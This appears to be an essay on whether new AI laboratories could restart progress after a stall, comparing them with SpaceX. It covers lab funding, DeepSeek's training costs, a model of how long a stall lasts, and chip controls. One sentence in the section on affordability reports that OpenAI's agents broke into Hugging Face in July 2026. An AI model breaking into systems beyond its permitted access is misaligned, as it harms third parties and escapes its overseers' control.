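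It is harder to say whether they will keep arriving. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated how much larger computing budgets would improve a model that wrote computer programs. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of working programs from about 65 to 75 percent. A billion dollars would have raised it only to 80 percent, and a trillion to 90. But by the time CSET published this, people had already beaten those scores by using existing models more cleverly.

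The same thing happened on a larger scale after *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (Chapman and Pigman, 2024) reported a growing belief in Silicon Valley that gains from larger models were running out. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer. Epoch's index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The sceptics may have been right about the old method of making models larger, but a new one had already begun to replace it. Launch also advanced mostly through new designs, but the next one took decades to arrive.

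If AI progress slows, the companies' behaviour should help to show why. Large profit margins and quick price cuts under pressure would point to weak incentives, as ULA's price cuts did in launch. If rival laboratories all slowed at about the same time while spending more and earning little, that would point to diminishing returns. Another company using the same methods would then run into the same limits, however strong its incentives.

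## Whether new organisations could restart AI progress after a stall

If every laboratory ran into the limits of the same methods, a newcomer could restart progress only by doing something the others had not tried. SpaceX did this by building a simple rocket while its rivals kept improving expensive ones. It also had enough money to survive three failed launches, NASA as an anchor customer, and the freedom to crash boosters on flights that customers had already paid for. Later it created its own demand with Starlink. A new AI laboratory can get most of these things, and two recent ones caught up with the leaders, or nearly did, within two years, but none has yet shown that it could restart stalled progress.

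### Two newcomers that caught up

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023. Its Grok 3 model took first place in Arena's user ratings 23 months later, whereas SpaceX first flew Falcon 9 eight years after its founding. xAI had raised about $12 billion by the end of 2024 and had set up 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in about four months. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost $3 billion.

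xAI used the same general methods as OpenAI and Google, where several of its researchers had worked. In July 2025 its next model, Grok 4, set a record on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of visual puzzles. So xAI did move the frontier a little, but it did so by spending heavily on methods that were still working.

DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in July 2023, seemed to show that a newcomer needed little money. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had released in December 2024, and later published the training costs of both.

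| Training stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3, later stages | 124,000 | $0.25 million |
| R1, reasoning | 147,000 | $0.29 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek said its figure for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments, and the figure also omits salaries and the purchase of the chips. Training used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 57 days. Buying them at about $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million, and Liang's fund had already assembled about 10,000 older Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's total is therefore more like the marginal cost of a Falcon 9 flight than the cost of developing the rocket.

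Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued at the time that V3 cost about what anyone should have expected, given how fast training costs were falling. He said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei was a competitor and wanted tighter export controls on chips, but if he was right, DeepSeek had not found a large saving that American laboratories had ignored.

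R1 was also less useful than its fame suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which must be an exaggeration. The paper rates two later open models much higher: GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

### Laboratories looking for other methods

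Many newer laboratories hope to find a different approach. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites an *Economist* count of 29 research laboratories founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. Three of the best known are below.

| Laboratory | Founded | Money raised | Results by early December 2026 |
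|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | $7–8 billion | No known model release |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | $2 billion in its 2025 round | Two models and a service for adapting models |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | $1.03 billion | Research, no announced product |

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded SSI to build a safe superintelligence without selling anything first. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarises his view that AI was in an age of research until 2020 and an age of scaling until 2025, and is now returning to research. He expects more data and computing to keep helping, but not to bring another leap like those of the past decade. He thinks today's models are far worse than people at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations.

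In July 2026 Nvidia invested a reported $5 billion in SSI. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within a year. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) says Nvidia got a rare look at SSI's secret research before investing. That Nvidia then invested is some evidence of progress, but it also gained a customer that had relied mainly on Google's chips. In August, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) repeated rumours that SSI's first model was close, but SSI had apparently still not released one by early December.

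Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, is less of a departure. It makes language models that other companies can adapt. Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, reports that the company admitted its first model, released in July 2026, was not the best available. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that the November successor scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks. The best model scored 60 on an earlier version of that index in June, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Even allowing for changes to the index, Thinking Machines is well behind. Investors still seem interested, since The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* reports talks at more than three times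 the $12 billion valuation of 2025.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years, has broken most sharply with language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes why he considers them a dead end. His company, AMI Labs, works on "world models", which learn to predict what will happen next in a scene. His preferred design predicts an abstract summary of the scene, so it does not have to guess unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf.

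Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from his circle in May supported the theory behind this design but also found current models brittle. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026) reports that in October LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed that a small model with good training data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This could be the kind of untapped room for improvement a newcomer needs. But a better picture of the world does not necessarily make a model more useful, and LeCun's company has a stake in the result. One of its co-founders says the company is still researching and building, with no timetable for a product (Okaz, *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*).

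It is too early to call any of the three a failure, since SpaceX itself took six years to reach orbit.

### What a newcomer can afford

SpaceX spent less than $800 million from 2002 to 2010, but competing in AI costs far more. The $23 billion that the 29 new laboratories raised in total would cover Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure for about seven months at its third-quarter 2026 rate. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*.

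A newcomer with less money needs a more efficient method. If a leading laboratory spends $C$ a year on computing for research and training, and the newcomer can spend $B$, each of the newcomer's dollars has to go

$$e = \frac{C}{B}$$

times as far. Anthropic's recent rate comes to about $40 billion a year. Suppose half of that pays for research and training and the rest for serving customers. SSI would then need a method 2.5 times as efficient, even if it spent $8 billion in a single year. AMI Labs would need one about 19 times as efficient.

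These factors are large but not absurd, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a fixed capability to about a third each year. But the leaders benefit from most of those improvements too, so a newcomer needs an idea they don't already have.

Testing such an idea is much cheaper than building a frontier model with it. At the prices DeepSeek assumed, half of AMI Labs' money would pay for about 90 training runs the size of V3. A failed test usually wastes only the money spent on chip time and salaries, so AI research is a good field for trying ideas that may fail. Some failures also affect other people, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

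A new AI laboratory also needs an anchor customer less than a new rocket company does. A programmer can try an unfamiliar model for a few cents, whereas the Air Force had to risk a billion-dollar satellite on an unfamiliar rocket. DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart about a week after R1 came out. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, but that was small compared with the $6.4 billion operating loss of SpaceX's AI business that year. AI laboratories now depend on investors as SpaceX depended on NASA, and investors can leave at short notice. Kistler lost its backers after Iridium went bankrupt, and a long stall in AI could frighten investors in the same way.

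The closest parallel to Starlink would be a laboratory that uses its own models to do AI research, since it would not depend on outside buyers for that work. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects using models this way to speed up progress a great deal within a year or two. But today's leading laboratories have the best models and the most chips, so they might restart their own progress before a newcomer could.

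### Can an old organisation do it?

Meta had money, chips and billions of users, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. That June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta put Wang in charge of a new laboratory, recruited researchers from its rivals with enormous pay offers, and later cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model.

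ULA took almost nine years to fly its Vulcan rocket after announcing it, whereas Muse Spark made Meta competitive again within a year, though it did not put Meta in the lead. So an established AI company can recover quickly if it is willing to replace its leaders and much of its staff. But Meta's new laboratory was nearly a start-up inside the company, so the case is a less clear test of whether the organisation has to be new.

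Meta was also using methods it knew worked to catch up. LeCun left while the company was concentrating on language models, and took his very different research programme with him. Reorganising to catch up may have made Meta less likely to find the next method.

### How fast a new method would spread

Followers in AI are usually months behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose weights companies don't release, by an average of four months. Its earlier estimate was three months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models once took more than a year to match GPT-4.

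Four months probably understates how far open models lag behind closed ones. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The four-month figure is lower because it counts from the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score, and that closed model may have scored much higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

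A company that is catching up knows which approach works and roughly what it can achieve. DeepSeek could see from OpenAI's first reasoning model that letting a model think for longer improved its results, even though OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model. After a stall, a newcomer would have no leader to copy. The speed at which companies catch up is therefore weak evidence that a newcomer could restart progress, though it is fairly strong evidence that others would copy one that did.

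Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. The founders of all three laboratories in the table came from OpenAI or Meta, and people also leave new laboratories for established ones. Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, reports that a third of Thinking Machines' team has left, some of them for Meta. An established laboratory could hire the people behind a promising method before the newcomer had enough chips to use it. SpaceX kept its lead in landing boosters for ten years, but an AI company would be unlikely to keep a lead that long.

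### How long a stall might last

The number of laboratories trying new methods should affect how long a stall lasts. Suppose that $n$ laboratories each have a chance $q$ of restarting progress in any year, and that there is a chance $h$ that no method within reach would work. The probability that the stall continues after $t$ years is

$$P = h + (1-h)(1-q)^{nt}$$

With $q$ at 3 percent, this gives:

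| Laboratories | Chance that nothing would work | Still stalled after 1 year | Still stalled after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 41% | 1% |
| 29 | One third | 61% | 34% |
| 5 | 0 | 86% | 47% |
| 5 | One third | 91% | 64% |

Nobody knows the real values, and the formula treats the laboratories as independent although they share ideas, suppliers and investors. Still, it shows why a forecaster should not assume that a plateau in AI would last for decades just because the one in launch costs did. Few companies were seriously trying to build cheaper rockets in the 1990s, while dozens of laboratories are looking for better AI methods now. But a stall could last much longer if it made investors close most of those laboratories, and having more laboratories would not help if none of them could overcome the limit that caused it.

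### Why risk could return

If newcomers can restart progress, neither a plateau nor a pause by today's leaders makes AI safe for long. A pause is easier to undo than a plateau because other laboratories can continue using methods that still work. If the leaders paused, open-weight developers would close the average gap in about seven months at their current rate of 14 points a year. They would probably take longer, because they have fewer chips and would have no new leading models to copy.

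OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company's September pause as having "a real competitive cost". OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards, and it now wants shared rules that would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI would benefit from rules that bind its rivals, but the problem is real. Christiano also thinks the industry should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to stop later if it must.

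A plateau would give people more time, but progress could be more sudden than usual when it ended. SpaceX had to build a factory before it could build many rockets, whereas a laboratory with a new method could run it in existing data centres. If computing capacity doubled every year during a three-year stall, the new method would start with eight times the capacity available when the stall began. Investment would probably slow during a stall, so the actual increase would probably be smaller.

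Safety techniques developed for language models might also work badly on a system built differently. SSI's plan to skip intermediate products would give outsiders less warning of what such a system could do, although SSI promises to keep safety ahead of capability.

The extra time would still be valuable, though whether it reduces the danger depends on how people use it. Even in seven months, researchers could study existing models and fix known weaknesses. In a few years, governments could write rules and train inspectors.

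### Could governments keep newcomers out?

The main reply to this argument is that governments could prevent a restart by controlling chips or requiring a licence for large training runs. Frontier models need tens of thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. A government could therefore block a rival to Anthropic more easily than it could find every small team with a clever idea.

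Chip companies will not do this on their own. *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO* describes Nvidia's central role as both funder and supplier of AI companies. Nvidia has invested in SSI and Thinking Machines, and it gains from having more laboratories to sell to.

Existing controls have not stopped newcomers either. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within American export limits, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it, though Washington had banned sales of the chip to China by then. V3 would also have slipped under a licensing threshold that looked strict at the time. The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is roughly

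$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ now stands for operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) in use for each token, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, three times as many. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, a regulator would have to cut any threshold to a ninth after two years to cover the same capability.

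Licensing would also require an official to decide which newcomers to trust. That may be acceptable during a safety pause, when the most likely challengers are companies scaling up known methods with large numbers of chips. Controls would be much less reliable after a plateau. If LeCun is right that small models can do far more than they do now, the laboratory that restarts progress may need no more chips than it already has.
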